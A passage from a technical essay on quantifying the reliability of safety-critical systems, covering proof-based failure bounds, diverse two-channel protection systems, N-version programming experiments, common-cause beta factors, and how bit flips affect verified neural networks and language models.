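The second term is the rate at which separate faults arrive too close together, which was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ per hour for the 130 FIT chip. If 1% of that chip's particle strikes flip two neighbouring bits, the first term is 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, almost 300 million times larger. An assessor who calculated only the chance of two independent flips would therefore miss nearly all of the risk.

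Engineers can raise c by allowing more faults in the model, but each addition makes the proof harder, and some make it impossible. For example, no theorem can show that a voter recovers a bit when all three copies are wrong. Theorem provers can help with part of the estimate. Abbasi, Hasan and Tahar (2013), in *Formal Analysis of Soft Errors using Theorem Proving*, modelled electrical noise in a memory chip's read circuit in a theorem prover, but they had to assume that the noise follows a normal distribution.

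Otherwise c has to be estimated from a sample of real faults. If a chip has 300 FIT of faults and the design can leave at most 1 FIT outside the model, c must be at least 99.67%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes a sample of about 900 faults with none outside the model. A neutron beam can supply such a sample, but only of faults caused by neutron strikes.

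## Putting a probability on verified software being free of faults

The bound P(A fails) + P(V fails) needs a number for its second term, the probability that a proof does not show what its readers think. Engineers can sample hardware faults with a neutron beam, but they have no comparable way to sample mistaken proofs. In 2000 Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability at City University in London, proposed a way for assessors to express their doubt about a proof as a probability.

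### Possible perfection

An assessor who does not accept that a program is perfect may still accept that it is possibly perfect, and assign a probability to that. "Perfect" here means that the program never suffers a critical failure, however long it runs, whereas "correct" means only that it meets its written requirements, which may be wrong.

Rushby derives a bound on failure from this idea. On any one demand,

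P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect)

The first product is zero, because a perfect program does not fail. Nobody knows how often an imperfect program fails, so Rushby makes the most pessimistic assumption, that it fails every time. This gives

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect)

The probability of imperfection is one minus p, the probability of fault-free software that Rushby and his colleagues used to explain aviation's software levels.

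*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) compares developing a program to drawing a ball from an urn that holds every program similar teams could have written for the same job with the same methods. The probability of imperfection is the share of those programs that are faulty. Nobody can examine them all, so an assessor's figure is a belief about that share. To show by observation, with 95% confidence, that the share is below 10⁻⁴, engineers would need about 30,000 such programs with no critical fault in any of them.

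### Two channels at Sizewell B

If a system relies on one program, and an assessor will not put the probability that the program is imperfect below 10⁻⁴, the bound on the probability of failure is also 10⁻⁴. Estimating the probability of imperfection is more useful when a simple system backs up a complex one.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, trace their work to the difficulty of assessing the protection system of the UK's Sizewell B nuclear plant in the early 1990s. The plant's Primary Protection System has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it tests its own hardware and manages redundant parts. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was perfect, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻³. The Secondary Protection System does much less, is hard-wired, and needs no software.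 Either system can shut down the reactor alone.

Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would be a mistake, because different programs tend to fail on the same difficult demands, as experiments have confirmed. For example, suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the others. Each channel then fails on 10⁻³ of all demands, so the product is 10⁻⁶. Even if their failures are independent among the hard demands, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of all demands, which is 100 times the product.

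Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply a probability of failure by a probability of imperfection. The complex channel, A (unrelated to the hardware assumption A), fails on a random demand with probability pA, and the simple channel, B, has an imperfect design with probability pB.

| Channel A on this demand | Channel B's design | Does the system fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Perfect | No |
| Works | Imperfect | No |
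| Fails | Perfect | No |
| Fails | Imperfect | Possibly |

In the last row, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × pB

= pA × pB

The final step requires A's failure on this demand to be independent of B's imperfection. Imperfection is a property of B's design, so it does not vary with the difficulty of the demand. If we already know pA, learning that B has a fault somewhere does not make A more likely to fail on this demand. Learning that B has just *failed* would make A's failure more likely, because it suggests that the demand is hard.

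In the example with hard demands, an imperfect B fails on every demand that A fails on. If B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. Correlation between the channels' failures cannot raise this figure, because the bound already allows for the worst possible correlation.

Having a valid proof, like being perfect, is a fixed fact about a channel, but it cannot replace perfection in the theorem because a channel with a valid proof of the wrong specification can still fail. The assessor therefore has to judge how likely the channel is to be perfect, given the proof. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that assessors could have done this for Sizewell B's hard-wired channel, but they do not report that anyone did.

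### Rushby's figures for a proof

Rushby suggested in 2009 how an assessor might arrive at pB for a formally verified channel. In his example, channel A fails on 10⁻⁴ of demands, and he proposes a target of 10⁻⁴ for the probability that B is imperfect, so that the product is 10⁻⁸. He gives figures that he considers achievable for each way the proof could be misleading.

| How the proof could mislead | Figure | What would support the figure |
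|---|---|---|
| Someone formalised the requirements, design or assumptions wrongly | 10⁻⁴ | Proving theorems that ought to follow from the specification, and running the specification as a program |
| The analysis misses part of the system | 10⁻⁴ | Testing and review of the finished system |
| The proof software accepts a false theorem | 10⁻⁵ | A small trusted core, or an independent checker |
| Total | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | |

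The total is just over twice the target. To meet the target, the first two entries would each have to be about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. The difference matters little in practice, because the figures are rough powers of ten and the product rises only from 10⁻⁸ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁸.

The origin of the figures is a bigger weakness. Rushby offers them as beliefs that an assessor could reasonably hold after careful work. Other people found mistakes in some of his specifications, though none invalidated his theorems. He also knows of no case in which a major proof tool produced a false theorem that someone then used in a larger project. This record is encouraging but falls far short of the 30,000 cases that could support 10⁻⁴ directly. In a later paper, Rushby and colleagues suggest counting the certified systems that have been in service without a relevant failure, but they concede that this method also has weaknesses.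 Littlewood and Rushby use a more cautious 10⁻² for pB in their example, and admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

The total also leaves out the possibility that the requirements are wrong. Rushby reasons that the requirements for a simple backup come directly from the safety case, so a mistake there would undermine the whole system's certification, not just the proof.

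The 1997 accident on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, shows why this omission matters. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as bad data. The aircraft was stalling and the roll rates were real, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did not fail, because it did what its designers had specified. Proving that its software met the specification would therefore not have prevented the reset.

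The same accident illustrates a drawback of adding a second channel. The bound pA × pB covers only failures to act, but an extra channel adds new ways for the system to act when it should not.

### When one doubt raises another

The theorem treats pA and pB as known numbers, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. For example, if channel A fails during testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the problem and so trust channel B less too.

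Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the problem. If they did, pA is 10⁻⁴ and pB is 10⁻³. If they did not, pA is 10⁻² and pB is 10⁻¹. The averages are about 1.1 × 10⁻³ and 1.1 × 10⁻², and their product is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the average of the product is about 10⁻⁴, more than eight times higher, and almost all of it comes from the 10% chance of a misunderstanding.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that beliefs about the two channels can be linked only through something the channels share, such as a sensor or a misread requirement. They ask the assessor to reserve a probability C for shared causes and to assume that, if one exists, the system always fails. The bound becomes

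P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessor's average values for pA and pB when there is no shared cause.

They consider 10⁻⁷ plausible for the shared causes, but they use 10⁻⁵ so that C also covers any remaining link between the beliefs. They model this on the "claim limit". British assessors often refuse to accept any probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and guidance for the UK's civil nuclear industry recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. With PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If both were 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵. Zhao and colleagues mention a claim of 10⁻⁹ for the combined control and instrumentation safety systems of a newer reactor design, the UK EPR, which is 10,000 times lower than the recommended limit.

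Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo's rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", needs no assumption about how the beliefs are linked. If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴, the assessor can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The rule puts no limit on the failure probability in the other 15% of cases.

Zhao and colleagues calculate the effect of that gap. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pB is below 10⁻². The best guaranteed limit on the average failure probability is then about 0.05, because both doubts could be justified at once, in which case the system might fail on every demand. If the assessor is also certain that pA is at most 10⁻³ and pB at most 10⁻¹, the limit falls to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶. Nearly all of this is 0.05 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹, so the result depends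 mainly on the two limits the assessor claims to be certain of.

Testing provides only slow help with pB. A program that almost never fails will pass the same tests as a perfect one, so even an endless run of successes may not make perfection more probable. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability no greater than some tiny number ε. The bound becomes

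P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

where pB is now the probability that channel B is not quasi-perfect. A reactor that needs its protection system twice a year for 50 years has a 99% chance of seeing no failure if ε is 10⁻⁴. That might seem good enough, but ε enters the bound at almost its full value, with no help from channel A, because a quasi-perfect channel can still fail on the same hard demands as A. Engineers who want a bound of 10⁻⁵ need an ε below 10⁻⁵.

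In one of the paper's examples, ε is 10⁻⁶ and the assessor starts with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the programs in the urn are perfect. The limit on pB is 10% after one successful demand, 4.7% after 1,000 and 2.5% after 100,000. It becomes negligible only after 10 million.

### Adding the hardware back

Littlewood and Rushby set hardware failures aside because they consider them less likely and better understood than design faults. For fault-tolerant systems, *Formalism in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2010) recommends the same division of work as in NASA's voting computers, with a proof for the design and a separate calculation for the hardware.

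In the two-channel case, let hA and hB be the probabilities that each channel's hardware is broken when a demand arrives. Channel A then fails with probability at most pA + hA, and channel B is imperfect or broken with probability at most pB + hB. If c is the probability of a shared cause that defeats both channels, then

P(system fails) ≤ (pA + hA)(pB + hB) + c

The theorem does not justify all of this multiplication. Unlike a design fault, a relay failure happens at a particular time, and an earthquake could create a demand on the reactor's protection system and break both channels at once. The product is valid only if c includes all such links. If hA were 10⁻⁴ and one in ten of channel A's hardware failures had a cause that also disabled channel B, c would have to be at least 10⁻⁵.

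The table uses pA = 10⁻³ and hA = 10⁻⁴ throughout. The values of hB are the earlier results for a controller that develops hidden dangerous faults at 500 FIT. They are about 2 × 10⁻⁴ with monthly tests and 2 × 10⁻³ with yearly tests. The smaller value of pB is the sum of Rushby's figures.

| pB | hB | c | (pA + hA)(pB + hB) | Total | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | pA × pB and c equally |
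| 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | c |
| 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | pA × pB, with pA × hB close behind |
| 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | pA × hB |

With c at the claim limit of 10⁻⁵, the shared cause accounts for most of the total once channel B has a good proof. In the second row, a flawless proof and hardware that never fails would together lower the total by less than 5%.

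If engineers could justify 10⁻⁷ for c, channel B's hardware would matter much more. In the last row, a flawless proof would lower the total only from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, while testing the hardware monthly instead of yearly would lower it to 5.5 × 10⁻⁷.

### Do the confidence figures mean anything?

The arithmetic depends on whether assessors can put useful numbers on their own confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, doubt that anyone has shown they can. They examined twelve techniques that calculate confidence in an assurance argument's conclusion from confidence in its parts, but the two-channel theorem was not one of them.

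Proponents had usually supported each technique with a single example in which the result looked plausible. Graydon and Holloway got implausible results from nine of the techniques by changing the examples slightly. For two of the other three, they had no worked example to reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable.

Only two techniques came with empirical evidence. In an experiment, the judgements of 31 master's students typically differed from one technique's predictions by about one category on a five-point scale, and the researchers had used the same data to set up the technique. For the other technique, 13 of 21 safety experts surveyed agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway conclude that such techniques need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system should enter service.

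Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, answer several of the counterexamples. In one, an argument rests on two claims, with 95% and 50% confidence, and a technique that averages them gives 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten claims of 95% each raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because each of the ten claims has only a tenth of the evidence and should have less confidence than the original claim.

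In another counterexample, averaging hides one very weak claim among many strong ones. The reply is that reviewers should check the argument's logic first, and would reject a claim they did not believe. This works for a claim with almost no support, but is less convincing for one that reviewers accept with reservations. If 19 claims have 99% confidence and one has 60%, the average is still 97%, and an assessor would notice the problem only by looking at the individual figures.

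Bloomfield and Rushby have stopped recommending the sum of doubts as a general method, because it is too pessimistic for long arguments. If an argument rests on twenty claims, each held with 95% confidence, the doubts add up to 100%, which leaves no guaranteed confidence in the conclusion. This pessimism is a minor problem for a bound with only two or three terms, such as P(A fails) + P(V fails).

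Littlewood and Rushby prove that the multiplication in their two-channel theorem is valid, so counterexamples like these do not refute the theorem. Its inputs still need evidence, however. Engineers can measure pA by testing, but pB and C are judgements that nobody has compared with outcomes.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the effect of a mistaken argument:

R = Pok × Rok + (1 − Pok) × R¬ok

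Here Pok is the probability that the argument is right, Rok is the risk if it is right, and R¬ok is the risk if it is wrong. If we assume the system always fails when the argument is wrong, the formula is the same as Littlewood and Rushby's bound, with C equal to 1 − Pok. Setting C to 10⁻⁵ therefore means being 99.999% sure that nothing shared by the two channels is wrong.

Suppose instead that an assessor is 99% sure of an argument that gives a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the worst consequence of a mistake is that only channel A provides protection, R¬ok is 10⁻³ and the overall risk is 3 × 10⁻⁵. If a mistake could leave a system that fails on one demand in ten, the overall risk is 10⁻³, 50 times the figure the argument supports.

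## Experiments on whether redundant systems fail independently

The failure probabilities for NASA's voting computers come from multiplying the chances that separate processors fail, which is valid only if the processors fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby built their two-channel theorem to avoid that assumption. Engineers could do without both if they ran a finished system until they had measured its failure rate, but aviation requires failure rates so low that this would take far too long.

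### How long a direct test would take

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers testing ten copies at once could expect the first failure after 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies they would wait about 114 years. One failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, so a statistically respectable test would take even longer.

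Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how much a test without any failures is worth. If observers have no prior opinion about a system and see it run for t₀ hours without failing, then for them

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half, so an assessor must already have observed 10⁹ failure-free hours to have even odds of another 10⁹. An assessor with a strong prior belief can claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on that belief. For example, to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the assessor must essentially have believed that figure before the test.

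Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't reduce the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used published data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the flight target after 23 fixes, assuming ten inputs a second, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

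Systems that rarely have to act are easier to test. If a system receives one input a day and a simulator can run each test in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 1.3 years of testing for the same target. Cheap computers have since made such campaigns more practical. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. They also object to people citing their earlier paper for a universal limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

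If a development method has succeeded on all n past projects and an assessor knows nothing else, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even ten successes out of ten leave a one in twelve chance of failure. The same formula could quantify doubt about formal proofs, P(V fails), but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

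### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and a voter takes the majority answer. This would get around the testing problem if the versions failed independently. Suppose three versions each fail on one execution in a million and run once a second. With independence, two or more fail together about 3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 10⁻⁸ times an hour. Testing can establish the failure rate of each version, and the joint rate can be calculated from it. Without independence, as Butler and Finelli show, two or more of the same versions could fail together at any rate from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

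John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in the mid-1980s. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile, all from one specification. After the programmers tested their own work, each version had to pass a different set of 200 acceptance tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million inputs, chosen to match what engineers at Boeing considered realistic use.

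Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports that more than one version of a program failed on the same input far more often than independence predicts. They rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on 0.9% of inputs.

NASA then led a similar experiment with 20 versions from four universities, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The results were also inconsistent with independent failures. The table gives the average results from both experiments. Its independence row is three times the square of the single-version failure rate.

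| | Knight and Leveson | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 20 |
| Inputs | 1,000,000 | 921,000 |
| Failure rate of one version | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| Failure rate of three versions voting, if independent | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Failure rate of three versions voting, as measured | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

Voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 17 in Knight and Leveson's experiment and about 30 in NASA's. But the voting trios still failed more often than independence predicts, about 27 times as often in Knight and Leveson's experiment and about twice as often in NASA's.

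### The dispute

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting the experiment.

The critics blamed the coincident failures on a casual process and classroom programmers. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The critics also cited a newer UCLA experiment with six versions, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that the test is whether versions fail on the same input, because a voter compares outputs. In their own programs, faults in unrelated parts of the code had caused failures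 on the same inputs. The UCLA team had not published failure rates, so its data could not show whether its versions failed together.

Avizienis also considered the problem too small, because its specification was six pages long and UCLA's was 64. According to Knight and Leveson, the UCLA document was long partly because it prescribed algorithms, which made the versions more alike. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that three versions giving three different wrong answers have not misled anyone, because the voter detects that they disagree. This objection has some merit outside aviation, but only for systems that can safely stop.

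The NASA result is the best evidence for Knight and Leveson's view. The programmers in that experiment used a method close to UCLA's, and John Kelly, another of the former students, was one of the researchers who reported that the programs did not fail independently there either. But all of these experiments used short programs written by students. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied, and they did not know whether professionals would do better. One of their programmers had more than ten years of professional experience, but that programmer's faults still coincided with those of a student who had none.

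Experiments of this kind can refute independence but can't confirm it at the failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli give an example in which versions each fail 10⁻⁵ times an hour and fail together 10⁻⁷ times an hour. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour for the voting system, about 300 times too low.

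### Why separate teams fail together

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model that explains how programs written in complete isolation can still fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might have written which fail on input x. A hard input has a high θ. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

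P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the independence prediction. The variance is never negative, so in this model separate teams match that prediction only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise they do worse. In the earlier example, 1% of demands were hard and each channel failed on a tenth of those. The mean of θ is 10⁻³ and its variance is about 10⁻⁴, so nearly all joint failures come from the variance.

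Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that use deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ₁ and θ₂, and

P(both fail) = (mean of θ₁) × (mean of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance can be negative, which makes joint failure less likely than under independence. If no demand were hard for both methods, their programs would never fail together. If 1% of the demands that are hard for one method were also hard for the other, the joint failure probability would be 10⁻⁶, the same as under independence. If all of them were, it would be 10⁻⁴ again.

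The model gives engineers a reason to prefer different algorithms, sensors or physical principles to a second team using the same approach. It doesn't make the probability of joint failure much easier to estimate, because estimating the covariance takes about as much data as observing joint failures directly. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that diversity improves reliability but no agreement about how much. Debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike, a trade-off that *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines.

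Rushby wrote in 2009 that engineers had largely abandoned the simple form of N-version programming, while simple monitors for complex software remained common. The cost of writing several versions was one obstacle, and it has fallen. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions written by large language models. By Littlewood and Miller's account, versions from a single model would help only to the extent that they tended to fail on different inputs. Versions from different models may also tend to fail on the same inputs if the models were trained on much the same code.

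### Shared causes in hardware

Independence is a better assumption for physical failures. Butler and Finelli accept it for isolated processors but reject it for design flaws in both hardware and software. Even well-separated processors share conditions that could make them fail together, such as heat in the equipment bay, servicing by the same mechanic and parts from the same batch.

Engineers usually allow for such causes with the beta factor, written β, which is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause that disables every channel. If each of n channels fails with probability p, and k failures end the majority, then

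P(system fails) ≈ βp + C(n, k) × [(1 − β)p]ᵏ

The table applies this to the earlier flight computers, with p = 10⁻³ for a ten-hour flight.

| Processors | β = 0 | β = 0.1% | β = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |

With β at 1%, shared causes keep the probability of system failure at 10⁻⁵ or higher, however many processors are used. That is nearly 300,000 times the probability for seven processors that fail independently, and 1,000 times aviation's target for a flight of that length. Redundancy can reduce a single channel's failure probability by at most a factor of 1/β, so once there are five processors, the choice of β matters more than the number of processors.

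The model is crude, because a real shared cause might disable two of seven processors and leave the rest working. IEC 61508 includes a correction for this. If any one of four channels is enough for the system to function, engineers may multiply β by 0.3, which lowers the floor without removing it.

Engineers using IEC 61508 choose β with a questionnaire. They award points for measures such as separating the cables, using different technologies, controlling access and training the maintenance staff. The total gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for the logic, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. The points mostly reflect engineering judgement.

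Nuclear analysts have more data, from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission database of common-cause events in plant records. They use it to estimate β and more detailed versions of it. Typical values run from about 1% to 10%. Most of the events involve pumps, valves and diesel generators, so the data are of little use for estimating β in flight computers.

The software experiments gave results of a similar size. Systems that voted among several versions failed about 6% as often as a single version in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and about 3% as often in NASA's.

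An airline could show with 95% confidence that β, the fraction of failures that are shared, is below 1% by observing about 300 processor failures, none of them shared. At 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, that takes 3 million processor-hours, which 100 aircraft with seven processors each would accumulate in about 17 months at 3,000 flight hours a year. But seven processors meet aviation's target only if β is below about 10⁻⁵. Showing that would take 300,000 failures, or more than 1,400 years of flying by the same fleet. Assuming independence therefore doesn't avoid the testing problem, because testing the assumption takes almost as long as testing the whole system.

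### Different processors, different programs

β is effectively 100% for a design bug in identical processors, so designers make the channels different. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky report in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that nuclear plants commonly use diverse protection channels for this reason, and that alternatives without software, such as simple sensors, are disappearing from the market.

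The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three lanes. The lanes in each computer use processors from AMD, Intel and Motorola, and a different compiler translates the program for each. This protects against a bug in one processor or compiler, but the source program is largely the same in every lane, so a mistake in it would reach all of them.

Airbus went further in diversifying software. The A320 has two types of main flight-control computer, with different suppliers and processors. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel, which run separately written programs. The two types of computer also control partly different surfaces, which is closer to the different methods in Littlewood and Miller's model than to a second team solving the same problem. Neither manufacturer's design protects against a mistake in requirements that all the channels share.

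Littlewood and Rushby note that the Airbus fleets have had enormous exposure in service, with apparently no critical failures in systems that use diverse software. They do not count the 2008 A330 accident against diversity, because the faulty algorithm had no diverse backup, but they take it as a warning that sensor processing can remain a single point of failure.

For joint failures, as for any other cause of catastrophe, the A320 family's record supports only the earlier bound of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. It also can't separate the effect of diversity from that of careful development, since no comparable fleet flies the same software without diverse channels. Boeing and Airbus made different choices, and the absence of accidents doesn't show which was better. A log of every disagreement between channels would be more informative than a count of accidents. Three hundred genuine single-channel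 failures with no joint failure would support a β below 1% for the whole design, including its software.

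## Flipping bits in neural networks whose behaviour was verified

The proofs for line 14 and for NASA's voting computers concern programs and designs that people wrote. Researchers can also prove properties of small neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A hardware fault can change these weights in memory.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In each layer, every neuron multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, which often just replaces a negative total with zero. A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a finished network, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that

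for every x in X, N(x; w) is in Y

where N is the network and w is the full list of its weights. X might contain every image that differs slightly from a particular picture of a 7, and Y every output that ranks "7" highest. Testing can't establish this, because X contains more images than anyone could try.

The theorem holds only for the weights in w. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a tiny network with four-bit weights and two outputs, which picks the answer with the larger output. For one input the outputs are 0 and −0.14, so the network picks the first answer. One weight in the last layer is −1, stored as 1111. If the first bit flips, the weight becomes 0111, or 7, the second output rises to 1, and the network picks the second answer. The theorem is still true of the original weights, but the computer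 is no longer running that network. The hardware assumption A in "A implies S" therefore has to include the claim that memory still contains the weights the verifier analysed.

### One weight in several formats

The damage depends mainly on which bit flips. Computers usually store weights in floating point, as a sign, a fraction and an exponent. The weight 0.078125, for example, is 1.25 × 2⁻⁴. The 32-bit format adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so −4 becomes 123, or 01111011 in binary. If the first of these digits flips, the stored exponent becomes 251, and the weight becomes 1.25 × 2¹²⁴.

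An 8-bit integer network stores each weight as a whole number of equal steps. If the largest weight in the layer is 0.1167, one step is 0.1167/127, and a weight of 0.078125 is stored as 85 steps, or 01010101. Flipping the first bit turns 85 into −43, a change of 128 steps, which is slightly more than the layer's largest weight. No single flip can change an 8-bit weight by more than this.

| Format | Bit that flips | 0.078125 becomes |
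|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point (float32) | Top exponent bit | 2.7 × 10³⁷ |
| 32-bit floating point (float32) | Last bit of the fraction | 0.078125 ± 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 16-bit with an 8-bit exponent (bfloat16) | Top exponent bit | 2.7 × 10³⁷ |
| 16-bit with a 5-bit exponent (float16) | Top exponent bit | 5,120 |
| 8-bit integer | Sign bit | −0.040 |
| 8-bit integer | Last bit | 0.077 |

Any weight smaller than 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit always makes the weight larger. Huang, Di and Li (2026) found in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that language models recovered best from flips in integers, then float16, float32 and bfloat16. The table is consistent with this order. A random flip is also twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit in bfloat16 as in float32, which has twice as many bits.

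### Random flips in language models

Huang and colleagues tested three language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights on 13 tasks. In each trial they flipped one random bit, either in a weight or in an activation (a value the network computes along the way), and they ran ten trials per question for each kind of fault. Flipping a weight imitates a memory error and affects the rest of the answer, while flipping an activation imitates an arithmetic error and affects one pass through the network. The table gives the three models' average accuracy on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and on writing short programs (HumanEval).

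| Task, and when the flip occurred | No fault | Flipped activation | Flipped weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions, while reading the prompt | 83.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Yes-or-no questions, while producing the first word | 83.7% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| Programs, while reading the prompt | 42.4% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| Programs, while producing the first word | 42.4% | 38.5% | 37.4% |

A yes-or-no answer depends on a single word, so an arithmetic error while the network is producing that word does the most harm. A wrong weight distorts every word the network writes, and a program can run to hundreds of words.

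Huang and colleagues do not report the share of flips that changed an output. But each trial had one flip, so a fall of 4.2 points means at least 4.2% of flips turned a right answer into a wrong one. The share that changed the text in some way must be larger. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy can look stable while the quality of the text falls significantly.

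Most of the accuracy loss comes from one bit position. Flipping the top exponent bit of a float16 activation reduced the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi model on the yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 62.8%. Accuracy after flips in other positions ranged from 80.5% to 92.9%, and much of that spread is probably noise, since the upper end is above the fault-free score. If only the top exponent bit mattered, a random flip in a 16-bit number would reduce accuracy by (84.0 − 62.8)/16, or 1.3 points on average, which is close to the measured loss of 1.29.

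Some language models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A flipped weight lowered the score of a 41.9-billion-weight mixture on the yes-or-no questions by 1.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the ordinary Phi model. Only 20% to 30% of the experts were active, so many flips hit weights that the model was not using. Flipped activations did similar damage in both models. A single flip in the router can make it select the wrong experts and severely degrade the output, but the router holds less than 0.1% of the weights.

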